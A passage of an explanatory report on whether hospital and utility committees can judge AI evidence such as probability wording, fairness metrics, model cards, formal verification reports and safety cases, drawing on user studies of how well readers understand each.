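Some claims use a phrase such as "unlikely to miss a deteriorating patient" instead of a number. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tried to make such words precise by giving each a fixed range of probabilities. "Very likely", for example, means above 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a test of this system with almost 11,000 people in 25 samples and 17 languages. In every sample, people read the words as closer to 50% than the panel intended. The vast majority took "very likely" to mean about 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

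Half of the participants could consult the panel's table of definitions. The other half saw the numerical range beside the term each time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", and their readings came much closer to the intended meaning. This suggests that readers would understand vendors' terms better if the definitions appeared beside them rather than in an appendix.

Readers of medicine leaflets also shift their estimates towards the middle. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 120 patients who took statins. On average, patients who read that a side effect was "rare" put their chance of getting it at 18.0%, while those who saw the numerical equivalent put it at 2.1%. The review also covers a trial with 339 people in which adding a word to a numerical range raised their estimates for every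 side effect. This is consistent with Budescu's finding because the trial made a different comparison. Numbers improve on words alone, but adding a word to a number the vendor already has can make readers interpret it less accurately.

These misreadings can push a committee in the opposite direction from mistakes with percentages. A reader who thinks a "rare" failure happens one time in five may refuse a good system. Disagreement within the committee is probably the greater danger. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pools 24 studies and finds wide variation in what people take the same term to mean. Official scales also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that "likely" covers 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the IPCC and 60–90% for NATO. Committee members could therefore all sign off on "failure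 is unlikely" while each assumes a different level of risk.

It is even harder to convey how certain the evidence is. In the 2025 trials reported in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, adults read the results of a study of a public health measure. A plain-language statement about the certainty of the evidence helped, but most readers still misjudged that certainty. Adding a margin of error made their judgments worse, because they took it as a sign that the evidence as a whole was weaker.

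### Statements about fairness

Vendors may also write that a model is fair, and computer scientists have several definitions of that. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested whether the American public could follow three of them. They left out the mathematics and presented each definition as a rule for a manager who is hiring staff:

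- Under demographic parity, women make up the same share of job offers as of applicants.
- Under equal opportunity, the manager makes one kind of mistake equally often with women and men. The researchers tested two versions, one about hiring unqualified people and one about turning down qualified people.
- Under equalised odds, the manager makes both kinds of mistake equally often with women and men.

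The 147 participants in the first survey, which covered only demographic parity, answered an average of 6.2 out of nine questions correctly. One question was whether the rule always lets the manager send offers only to the best-qualified applicants; the correct answer is no. In the second survey, the researchers added pictures and randomly assigned each of 349 people to one of the four rules. They then discarded questions that did not fit with the others, and the average score on the rest was 53%. That score is probably not far above guessing, since most of the original nine questions had only two possible answers.

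Participants found the rule about turning down qualified applicants hardest, scoring 11 percentage points lower on it than on demographic parity after the researchers adjusted for education. People with a university degree scored 14 points higher than those who had not finished high school. The result for the hardest rule rests on only four questions, and several participants couldn't see why a manager would turn down a qualified person. In a hospital, the same rule means that an alarm misses an equal share of the sick patients in each group. The result may not carry over to that setting, because a nurse would find nothing odd about an alarm missing some patients.

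The surveys also compared understanding with opinion. In the first, people who disagreed with the rule scored 7.0 on average, and people who agreed with it scored 5.5. The second found a very weak link in the same direction (a correlation of 0.11). Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a fairness rule may also see its trade-offs. They also consider a more worrying possibility, that the people who understand least about bias in AI are the least likely to protest. Confidence was an unreliable guide to understanding, since it rose with scores in the first survey but was unrelated to them in the second. Asking people whether they are comfortable with a fairness section will therefore reveal very little about whether they understand it.

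### Labels and cards

A standard summary might avoid some of these problems. Researchers can test one by measuring whether people like it, understand it, and make better decisions with it. These measures can give very different results. For example, *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* found that almost nobody could interpret test results given as percentages, while almost 30% could interpret them when given as counts, yet the two groups rated the information as equally useful.

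Medicine labels have the longest record of tests. In one experiment that Yang and colleagues describe, 80 people read leaflets with or without a section of headline points. They liked the section, but it did not help them find or understand more information. In another experiment, readers of three leaflets that complied with European rules found only 75% of the topics they looked for, but understood about 90% of what they found. Clearer headings and a better order might therefore help readers of a model card more than simpler sentences would.

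Readers can also score well on average and still have a dangerous gap in their understanding. When the FDA tested a label for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, on 710 people, 98.2% understood that they should give the first dose, but only 81.1% understood the whole sequence of checking the person, giving the drug and calling for help. Similarly, someone reading the model card for a ward alarm might understand everything except that the alarm doesn't apply to children.

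Evidence on decisions is much scarcer. Schwartz and Woloshin ran some of the best-known trials, using a one-page "drug facts box" they designed to list a medicine's benefits and side effects in a table of numbers. They published two randomised trials with Gilbert Welch in 2009. In one, 231 adults saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs with either the boxes or the usual small print. When asked which drug they would take, 68% of the people with boxes chose the more effective one, against 31% of the others. In the other trial, on preventing heart disease, 72% of people with boxes could state how much a statin would help, against 9% of those without.

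These choices were hypothetical. None of the 27 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed showed directly that a better label reduced medication errors or harm. Ancker, Benda and colleagues likewise conclude, in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, that the evidence on how numbers affect people is far stronger for perceptions than for behaviour.

Research on AI labels is at an earlier stage. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the one-page "Model Facts" label, which later influenced the short-lived federal disclosure rule. The label was meant to help front-line clinicians know when to use a model's output and when not to. The article argues for the label but does not test it on readers.

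Several newer designs have at least been shown to users. In a 2025 pilot reported in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, practitioners compared a restructured card with the original and preferred the new one for quick understanding in 93.5% of comparisons. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers a plain-language mode for regulators and other non-technical readers, with sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The people interviewed about it were generally positive, and one said it saved a lot of time. Both results show what users liked, and the prenatal study is a good reason not to treat them as evidence of understanding.

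*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card on the risks and benefits of an AI use with a full report. Each of the 235 participants (65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public) did a task with one or the other. In all three groups, people with the card worked faster and produced better work, which included an email that the researchers rated for quality. With the card, compliance experts averaged 3.59 for their emails, developers 3.53 and the public 2.92. Compliance experts therefore wrote emails at least as good as the developers', which is encouraging for a hospital that has compliance staff but no data scientist. However, some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions. The experiment also didn't measure how often people accept false claims, since a person can write an excellent email about a card that contains one.

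A well-designed card is also of little use if the developer leaves out the important parts. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 cards for some of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and found that six had no explicit section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. The sample is small, and these cards are written for developers who can experiment with the model themselves. Even so, a missing warning is harder for a reader to notice than a badly worded one. A proposed *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology* would sensibly require developers to state explicitly when a product has no research behind it.

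### When a clear figure is the wrong figure

A model card can follow all of this research and still mislead its readers. Suppose the vendor of the thousand-patient alarm replaces AUROC, percentages and vague words with a tree diagram and one sentence: "In our study the alarm sounded for 500 patients, and 450 of them were deteriorating." The sentence is true and every committee member understands it, but its figures are those in the bottom row of the table, because half of the 1,000 patients in the vendor's test were deteriorating. Developers often build test sets this way because they need far fewer patients to collect enough sick ones. On a ward where 2% of patients deteriorate, about five in six of the same system's alarms would be false.

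No improvement in format would warn the committee, and a better format might do harm if readers who understand a figure become more willing to rely on it. It would help to ask how many patients in the study had the condition and compare the answer with the hospital's own records. The committee can also ask other questions that are just as simple, such as what counted as deterioration, whether the vendor counted patients or individual scores, and whether an alarm counted as correct when the nurses were already treating the patient.

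The most useful things a hospital can ask the vendor for are three whole numbers. Out of 1,000 patients like the hospital's, how many will set off the alarm, how many of those will be deteriorating, and how many deteriorating patients will the alarm miss? In the example, the answers are 116, 18 and 2. A chief nurse can weigh these numbers against the staff on a night shift without knowing what an AUROC is. But the vendor can only give them honestly if someone has tested the alarm on patients like the hospital's, or has at least adjusted the figures for how often the hospital's patients deteriorate.

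## Can they judge a verification report?

Performance figures cover only tested cases. A formal verification report provides a mathematical proof about every case in a stated set, including untested ones. This makes it attractive to a utility, whose worst failures are too rare to measure.

A verification report claims that a mathematical model of the system satisfies a stated formula for every input in a stated set. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs through layers of simple arithmetic. Chechik, Kang and colleagues write in *Specification Engineering*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, that to verify a neural network, engineers must prove that it turns every input in one set into an output in another.

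### A proof about four pixels

Suppose a utility uses a camera to tell whether a switch at a substation is open or closed. To keep the arithmetic small, let each image have four pixels, with brightness x₁ to x₄ between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The classifier, the program that sorts the images, calculates

score = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄

and answers "open" if the score is above 0. An image with brightness 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4 scores 1.1, so the answer is "open".

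The vendor claims that this answer will stay the same if the brightness of each pixel changes by up to 0.1. Infinitely many images fit that description, so nobody can test them all, but the worst case is easy to find. Changes of that size can lower the score by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 0.6, which leaves 0.5. The vendor has therefore proved that

for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 0.1 at each pixel i, score(x′) > 0.

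If the vendor allows changes of 0.2, the proof fails. An image with brightness 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 scores −0.1, and the answer flips to "closed". Engineers call such a case a counterexample. A real network has far more numbers and needs software to find the worst case, but the result has the same form.

The proof is correct, but it leaves three questions open. First, the formula requires the classifier's answer to stay the same across the set, but the answer need not be right. If the switch in the picture was closed, the vendor has proved that the classifier is wrong about every similar image. Second, the system at the substation may differ from the model in the proof. It might round its numbers to save memory or run a newer version. Third, real images may fall outside the set, which contains only one photograph and its near neighbours. Fog or a knock to the camera can easily change a pixel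 by more than 0.1.

A computer program can check the proof, so the reader doesn't have to follow the mathematics. The reader still has to judge these three gaps, and an engineer who knows the substation can help judge all of them. But the engineer has to understand the formula before judging whether it captures the need.

### A correct proof of the wrong formula

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a formal specification can fail to capture what a customer needs. A customer wants a program that sorts a list. The specification requires the output to be in increasing order, and the developer proves that the program meets it. But a program that always returns an empty list would also meet it, because an empty list has nothing out of order and the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

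This kind of mistake is fairly common. Amster and colleagues cite a team that built a large set of specifications for testing AI programmers and then reviewed them by hand. About a tenth were too weak, and another sixth were poor translations of the task. Verification software cannot catch such faults. One of Amster and colleagues' own test sets had 182 specifications that did not match the customer's request, and all 182 passed verification.

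People therefore have to read specifications, and the best people to do so may not be logicians. Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson, in *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages*, write that in their experience human experts, not automated tools, find the most significant errors. For example, it takes an aerospace engineer to tell whether a specification includes every condition under which an aircraft's elevator must move to keep the plane stable.

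A trained model such as the ward alarm often has no full specification to read. But Ekaterina Komendantskaya, a speaker at the seminar that Chechik and colleagues organised, pointed out that people often know a limit the whole system must respect, such as a critical distance for a car or a critical dose for a drug. A formula for a dose limit may be short enough for a pharmacist to check.

### Sixty-two readers and a robot

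Researchers often claim that people can easily interpret formal specifications. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, a notation for rules about time that uses terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". None of the papers had tested the claim on readers other than its own authors.

So the three researchers, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tested it themselves. They recruited 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods, the field that specifies and verifies systems mathematically. The participants learned a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team's robots won by bringing the flag home while avoiding red robots that never moved. They practised with feedback and then made 30 judgements each. For each one, they saw a starting map and a set of rules for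 the blue robots, and decided whether robots that followed the rules would always win.

Suppose the rules require a robot to reach the flag within 20 steps, return within 40, and stay in the bottom four rows. A red robot is standing in the third row. The robot can win by going around the red robot, but the rules also permit it to go straight into the red robot, so they do not guarantee a win.

Participants could choose from three answers: the rules were valid because every permitted plan won, invalid because some permitted plan lost, or invalid because no plan could satisfy them. A false acceptance means calling invalid rules valid.

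On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. This comparison is slightly unfair to the participants, because they apparently got no credit for rejecting bad rules for the wrong reason, even though a hospital that rejected a bad system for the wrong reason would still avoid it.

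Participants usually judged valid rules correctly but misjudged most of the rules that let blue lose, which is more worrying than their average score. Given the overall accuracy of 45%, they must have answered fewer than about 40% of the invalid cases correctly. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

The rules appeared in three formats: a raw formula, English text with each condition on its own line, and a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the researchers detected no effect of format on accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols were therefore probably not the main obstacle. Readers also had to think through everything the rules allowed, which is just as hard in English.

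People more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the link was weak (a rank correlation of 0.28). The 13 people who knew the field well were very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong. If one member of a hospital committee can read the notation, the others should not take that person's confidence as evidence that the reading is correct.

### Making readers show their work

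A team at the same laboratory then tried to improve performance with a standard teaching method, in which learners work with the material instead of only reading it. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) gave 55 people a similar game and ten rule sets each, and the only possible answers were "valid" and "invalid". This time the robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without getting too close to a red player.

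One group read the rules and answered. The others had to support their answers by first drawing paths on the map that obeyed the rules. They needed three winning paths to answer "valid" and one losing path to answer "invalid". Some of them also got feedback from software that rejected any path that broke the rules.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
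| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

The overall score was 65% ± 15%, which is better than a coin toss. The differences between the groups could easily have arisen by chance. People who drew paths spent about twice as long on the task for no reliable gain. The analysis left out eight people who gave up, so the score for everyone who started would probably be lower.

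The rise from 45% to 65% is not evidence of progress, because a guesser is right a third of the time with three answers and half the time with two. The 2024 experiment did not find the same bias towards approval, as accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rule sets. If it was 65% for both, readers accepted 65% of the valid rule sets and 35% of the invalid ones, a difference of 0.30, compared with 1 for a perfect judge.

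The paths people drew partly explain why drawing them did so little good. When the rules were invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with paths that obeyed the rules. The participants who gave these wrong answers understood the rules well enough to find three ways to win, but they missed the way to lose. A vendor's demonstration can mislead a committee in the same way, because a system can run successfully any number of times under a specification that also permits a disaster.

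One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for cases that obey the rules but defeat their purpose. They also suggest testing whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants are better than logicians at finding such cases. The answer could matter for hospital committees, which often include a lawyer.

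### Do trained readers do better?

People who use temporal logic in their work still misread it. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining the notation in a talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They then tested students taking a university logic course and researchers who already knew the notation.

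| Group | Errors when putting a formula into English | Errors when putting English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 later students, who thought aloud | 24% | 47% |

A committee mostly needs to read formulas, which is easier than writing them. But even at the researchers' 15% error rate, someone reading ten formulas would have about an 80% chance of misreading at least one, if the mistakes were independent. Ordinary formulas may be easier than the ones tested, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that people had gotten wrong before.

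Some of the mistakes would matter on a hospital ward. In temporal logic, the rule "if oxygen is low, the alarm sounds" applies only to the first moment of operation unless it has an "always" in front of it. An alarm could satisfy the rule by working for one second and then never again. Readers, including several of the researchers, often assumed an "always" that was not there. A committee that made this mistake would approve a proof that covers only the alarm's first moment of operation.

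People also misread "until". In temporal logic, "the alarm sounds until a nurse responds" implies that a nurse will eventually respond, which it doesn't in everyday English. Half of the 57 students missed this implication.

Siu and colleagues summarise earlier work on Z, another specification language. Rick Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z sometimes fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a specification referred to things in the real world. Years of experience predicted accuracy best. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer found more encouraging results, but they tested students who were taking a course on specification at the time. The students were right 89% of the time about what symbols meant, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations.

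The layout of a specification may matter more for trained readers than it did in the robot game. Zimmerman and colleagues gave 12 graduate students, half from computer science and half from aeronautics, the same aerospace specifications in several forms. For complicated conditions, nine of the 12 found tables the most readable, and seven ranked logical formulas last. The aeronautics students were about as accurate as the computer scientists but took almost an hour longer. This suggests that knowing about aircraft did not make up for unfamiliar notation.

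The same study also suggests that readers' preferences can be a poor guide to how well they understand a specification. All 12 students said a specification was easier to read when it grouped related states in a hierarchy, but half of them unknowingly made errors with the grouped version that they did not make with the plain one.

Simplifying the formulas is a safer improvement. At the 2025 seminar, Shahar Maoz described an experiment with 181 participants on what makes logical formulas hard to understand. Removing negations ("not") and reducing the number of operators were among the changes that helped most, and a follow-up with 57 people supported using software to rewrite formulas this way. The hardest question in the 2024 robot experiment, with only 32% correct, also contained a negation, although people had no special trouble with other questions that contained negations.

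Practising engineers also struggle with formal verification results. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 41 engineers at the car-parts maker Bosch, of whom 44% called formal notation hard to understand and 34% called it easy. In a separate study, 13 engineers who knew some formal methods examined failed checks, in which a component's specification did not fit that of the whole system. Four identified all the inconsistent statements from the software's raw output, and nine did so with an explanation in plainer language.

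Everyone saw the raw output first, so practice may account for some of the gain, although the system with the explanation was also more complicated. Even though the explanation named the inconsistent statements, four engineers identified only some of them. More importantly for a buyer, Kaleeswaran and colleagues explained counterexamples, which come from failed checks. A vendor's report will mostly list checks that passed, which give the reader no counterexample to learn from.

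### Translating formulas back into English

AI can now translate a formula into plain English, so the committee might not have to read the notation. Amster and colleagues built a tool in which one AI model translates a specification without seeing the customer's request, and another compares the translation with the request. In one example, the customer wanted to remove the front element of a list, but the translation described a list containing "all elements except the last one", a mistake that someone who knows no logic can see.

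The tool works better when the translating model doesn't see the request. Showing it the request reduced the share of faulty specifications caught by 6 to 9 percentage points, probably because the model then translated the formula to match the request. A hospital could take the same precaution with a human translator by choosing someone who has not read the vendor's summary.

Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. Its average accuracy across faithful and faulty specifications was between 88% and 93%, depending on the language. The gap between its acceptance rates for faithful and faulty specifications was therefore about 0.76 to 0.86, compared with 0.30 for people in the 2024 robot experiment. But the tool's task was easier, because it compared two short statements, while the people had to work out everything that a set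 of rules permitted. Many of the planted faults were also crude, such as a statement turned into its opposite. Even so, the tool accepted 5.5% of the faulty specifications in one language and 11.6% in another.

Nobody read the translations in these tests, so the results do not show how many faults a nurse or a grid engineer would notice. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that people without training in logic cannot easily tell whether an AI-written formula matches the original requirement. It proposes short explanations that link each part of the requirement to a part of the formula, and timeline pictures that show what the formula allows. Both ideas are sensible, but the robot experiments are a reason to test them on readers before relying on them.

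Several studies have asked people to rate AI-written specifications. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in the notation rated such specifications about as highly as the reference versions. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people rated AI translations of food-safety regulations into a readable format highly for clarity and completeness, but their comments also mentioned omitted clauses and invented details. A committee that saw only the ratings would not know that parts of the law were missing.

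One of the seminar's working groups was willing to use AI to generate and explain specifications but strongly rejected using it for verification itself. Another group called it a "bad idea" to encourage non-experts to model a domain with AI's help, since they cannot evaluate what it produces. By "non-experts" the group meant people who don't know the domain, and it thought domain experts could use AI well. A chief nurse is a domain expert on the ward.

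Operators may also find it easier to show what they need than to write it down. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), people wrote rules for arranging objects and then tended to say that the rules did not capture what they had intended. Rules that software inferred from their demonstrations were more reliable. A hospital could therefore give the vendor real cases, each with the response it wants, and ask whether the formula permits all of those responses and forbids the wrong ones.

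### From a game to a control room

None of these experiments tested hospital or utility staff on a real verification report, and Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures directly to real-world checks. Their participants were new to the game, worked with abstract grid positions, and had only a short introduction to the notation. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer. A hospital committee, by contrast, knows its own ward, can spend a week on a decision and question the vendor, and has to live with the consequences.

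Some properties are also much simpler than the rules of the game. "The pump never delivers more than 5 millilitres an hour" contains one "never" and one number, and readers can understand it without imagining a robot's possible routes. A nurse can judge whether 5 is the right limit and whether it should be lower for children. The 45% and 65% figures are probably too pessimistic for formulas like this.

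These results may overstate how well people can judge longer specifications. The rule sets in the 2023 experiment were no longer than a paragraph, which Siu described to MIT News (2023) as "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". The goal was also clear, since everyone knew what it meant to win, whereas a hospital's staff may not have agreed on what they want from an alarm. Knowing the ward could even make an operator's judgment worse. The computer scientists Vinter studied reasoned less carefully when a specification mentioned familiar things, and a nurse who reads "the alarm sounds" may assume it behaves as alarms normally do.

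So a committee can reasonably judge a short, fixed limit on its own. When a specification combines several conditions over time, the committee should assume that its members will miss many of the faults, even if one of them has taken a course in logic. It can still ask the vendor to describe the worst behaviour the formula permits, and then judge only whether that behaviour would be acceptable. The vendor is best equipped to find that behaviour but has a reason not to look very hard, so an independent engineer would be a better person to ask.

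Proofs like the one about the substation camera are hard to judge for a different reason. The formula is simple, but the set of inputs is defined in units that mean nothing to the people who know the site. An engineer who has worked there for 20 years cannot say whether fog changes a pixel's brightness by 0.05 or 0.5. The utility can check how well the proof covers the site's conditions by giving the vendor last winter's photographs and asking what percentage fall within 0.1 of an image that the proof covers. If the answer is 3%, the proof does not apply to the other 97% of the photographs, even if it is correct.

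## Can they judge a safety case?

Operators want to know whether a system will be safe to use on their own site. A count of correct alarms or a proof about pixels gives only part of the answer. A safety case is supposed to provide the rest by combining tests, proofs, procedures and staffing plans into one argument, so its readers have to judge both the pieces and how they fit together.

In *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined* (2017), NASA researchers Heavner and Holloway divide an assurance argument into five elements: conclusions, premises, warrants, context and assumptions. Evidence is one kind of premise. A warrant is the reason the premises, if true, should lead the reader to accept the conclusion. Large arguments have several levels, and a conclusion at one level becomes a premise at the level above.

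### A safety case for the ward alarm

Suppose the vendor of a ward alarm gives the hospital committee a short safety case. Its top claim is that the alarm is acceptably safe to use on the hospital's adult wards, and three subclaims support it.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the alarm catches 90% of patients who will deteriorate | A test on 40,000 hospital stays that the developer did not use for training | The hospital's patients resemble those in the test |
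| Response: a nurse reaches the bedside within 15 minutes of an alarm | A timed trial on two wards of another hospital | No nurse has more than six patients |
| Missed patients: those whom the alarm misses come to no extra harm | A written policy that nurses keep up their usual rounds | Nurses follow the policy |

The warrant is that the wards will be at least as safe as they were if the alarm catches most patients in trouble, nurses respond promptly, and the patients it misses are no worse off than before.

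One of the two flaws planted in this case is in its staffing assumption. Each nurse on this hospital's night shift has eleven patients, so the timed trial is weak evidence of how fast anyone will respond at three in the morning. The chief nurse would notice this at once.

The other flaw is in the detection test. The developer shuffled all the hospital stays and set some aside for testing. But many people are admitted several times a year, so the same patient can appear in both the training and test data. The model may have partly learned to identify those patients from their age, long-standing illnesses and usual blood results, and memorised their outcomes. Engineers call this data leakage. Suppose the alarm catches only 70% of deteriorating patients who were not in the training data. Among 1,000 new patients, of whom 20 deteriorate, it would miss six rather than two.

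The developer's description of the test is still true, because none of the 40,000 stays was in the training data. A chief nurse or a lawyer has no reason to doubt it, but a data scientist would ask whether the developer had split the data by stay or by patient.

Anyone can ask that question after hearing it once, and the answer is easy to understand. So the committee needs to know what to ask more than it needs technical skill. A list of such questions would help, but it could never be complete, because data can leak in many ways. For example, the model might use an order for extra blood tests that doctors place only after noticing that the patient is getting worse.

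The table also has no row for the danger that false alarms will leave nurses less time for other patients. If the alarm behaves like the one in the thousand-patient example, it will sound falsely for 98 patients in every 1,000. Readers don't need machine-learning expertise to think of this danger, but if they work through the table row by row, they may check everything the developer wrote without asking what is missing.

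### Diagrams, prose and tables

Engineers usually draw safety cases as diagrams. The best-known style, Goal Structuring Notation, puts claims, strategies, evidence and assumptions in boxes of different shapes and links them with arrows. Its supporters believe diagrams make arguments easier to build and explain.

In *Safety Case Notations*, Holloway doubts that everyone finds the diagrams easy to follow, and says that he finds them difficult himself. He wrote out a small argument about a control system with three hazards in five other ways: ordinary prose, prose with each part labelled, an indented outline, a two-column layout like a school geometry proof, and nested brackets like those of a programming language. He points out that lawyers and philosophers argue about difficult matters for a living and mostly use ordinary prose.

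A hospital committee could follow the prose version without training. Its members would read, for instance, that one catastrophic hazard is under control because its probability, according to an analysis, is below one in a million per year, the limit for such hazards. But they could not tell from any of the five versions whether somebody did the analysis properly. Similarly, a better layout of the alarm's case might draw attention to the staffing assumption, but it would not reveal the leaked data.

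Holloway did not test his formats on readers. He thought a fair comparison would be very hard to design, because it would depend on the audience and on whether it is worse to fail to convince people of a true claim or to convince them of a false one. Apparently, nobody had run such a comparison when he wrote.

Heavner and Holloway later proposed two formats for different readers. People who know little about the system would get a document in full sentences that starts with the top claim, lists the premises below it and then argues for each of them from the bottom up. People who know more would get a table that leaves some steps for them to fill in. They based the formats on psychological research on how people learn from texts, not on tests with safety cases.

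Some of their advice concerns assumptions, the part of a case that an operator is best placed to check. They advise writers to state an assumption before the conclusion that depends on it. For example, a claim that four in five students in a room are male looks wrong until the reader learns that the room is in a boys' school. They also recommend stating each assumption only once, because repetition can make an assessor more confident in the system than is justified. In a long case, though, this could leave the staffing assumption many pages away from the response times that depend on it. A separate list of every assumption about the hospital would avoid that problem.

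People who work with safety cases see advantages in both diagrams and text. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine specialists, including two assessors from an American federal agency. One assessor described a safety case as a way to present a design to "somebody who doesn't know anything about it" and convince them it is safe. The other said the diagrams were very easy to understand "from a high level". But the specialists rated navigating large cases, especially those drawn as diagrams, as the most serious problem, and five recommended adding text and tables.

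Cheng and colleagues invited forty-five people to their study and nine accepted, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. All nine worked on safety-critical systems. They reported their opinions but did not have to find a flaw, and opinions can be a poor guide to accuracy, as they were with formal specifications.

### Do reviewers find the flaws?

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three finished industrial safety cases and found a significant number of logical fallacies. The fallacies followed common themes, which suggests that people could learn to look for them. Holloway recalls that the most cogent and easily understood case in this line of research was written in prose.

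In the alarm's safety case, for example, the developer offers a written policy as evidence that missed patients come to no extra harm. The policy states what managers want nurses to do, but nurses may act differently once they trust the alarm. A lawyer or a nurse could spot this gap as easily as an engineer. Another common flaw is concluding that a system is safe because the developer has dealt with every hazard on a list, without arguing that the list is complete.

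Three cases are too few to show how common such errors are, and counting fallacies does not give the rate at which reviewers miss them. Measuring that rate would require testing nurses, lawyers and engineers separately on safety cases with planted flaws. Reviews may fall short in practice partly because people do them by hand, which is laborious and requires expensive expertise (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*).

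Another reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The writer of a safety case sets out to show that a system is safe, which encourages them to collect favourable evidence. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a case free of this bias. Some of the specialists whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed worried that developers, who choose what to argue, can overlook or omit an awkward subject. A committee that badly wants an alarm may read the case with the same bias as the developer who wrote it.

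One remedy is to write the doubts into the argument. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, by Viger, Joyce and colleagues, describes a test at CERN, the European physics laboratory, where a protection system must remove the particle beams from the Large Hadron Collider before they damage it. The team built a case that lists specific doubts, or defeaters, beside the claims they threaten, usually beginning with "unless". One defeater to the claim that a stop signal would arrive in under 100 microseconds was that damage to the signal loop could interfere with it. The writers then had to answer the doubt with evidence or admit that it remained.

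The finished case had 506 parts, including 105 defeaters, and took 91.9 working days. CERN's engineers confirmed that ten of the defeaters were relevant and that the public documents did not deal with them in detail, though CERN's internal documents may have covered them. The engineers also corrected the team's judgement of 27 defeaters. These included two doubts that the team had wrongly dismissed as irrelevant and three that it had marked as unexplored although CERN had already dealt with them.

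Viger and colleagues calculate that they found 102 of the 108 relevant doubts, or 94%. The 108 include only doubts that somebody in the study thought of, so the true percentage could be lower. Most of the team worked for a company that specialises in safety cases, and several co-authors worked at CERN.

Their results are still a useful guide to what a review requires. Three of the four people who built the case came from a group that had more than 25 years of combined experience and had audited parts of the same protection system before. They still needed help from people who ran the machine. A hospital committee that gave one hour to a case of that size would have seven seconds for each part. The committee might do better to use the hour to write its own "unless" statements, such as "unless a nurse has more than six patients" or "unless two alarms sound at once". Nobody in the CERN study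 tried this with lay readers, but it requires knowledge of the ward, which the committee has.

### Benefits that few have measured

Many British regulators require safety cases, but Habli, Alexander and Hawkins concluded in *Safety Cases* that the evidence that they work is weak. Their criticism carries some weight because they work at the University of York, where other researchers developed much of the theory behind modern safety cases.

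The largest earlier review that Habli and colleagues discuss collected seven claims in favour of safety cases, including that they organise information better than conventional methods and clarify who is responsible for what. Its evidence came from publications and from interviews in which people described their own work. Other reports describe big projects that succeeded using safety cases, but Habli and colleagues call these reports little more than detailed anecdotes. Those projects might have succeeded without a safety case, or even done better by spending the money on more testing or by following a strict and detailed standard.

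The value of safety cases, like that of almost any safety method, is hard to prove because accidents are rare, companies keep their cases secret, and no firm wants to pay for the same safety work twice so that researchers can compare the results. Habli and colleagues do not conclude that safety cases are useless. They propose comparing a structured safety case with a detailed list of hazards and with the documents that aviation software already requires. Researchers would check how well engineers understood the dangers, then count safety incidents caused by software over five years.

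A safety case might also benefit its writers more than its readers. Habli and colleagues suggest that the manual work of writing a case may be valuable because it helps engineers understand their system better. A safety analyst told Cheng and colleagues that writing down the argument "forces you to be more rigorous in your thinking". If this is the main benefit, a hospital that receives a finished case from a vendor gets little of it. It would learn more by writing its own short case for its wards.

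### Why a confidence score does not rescue the reader

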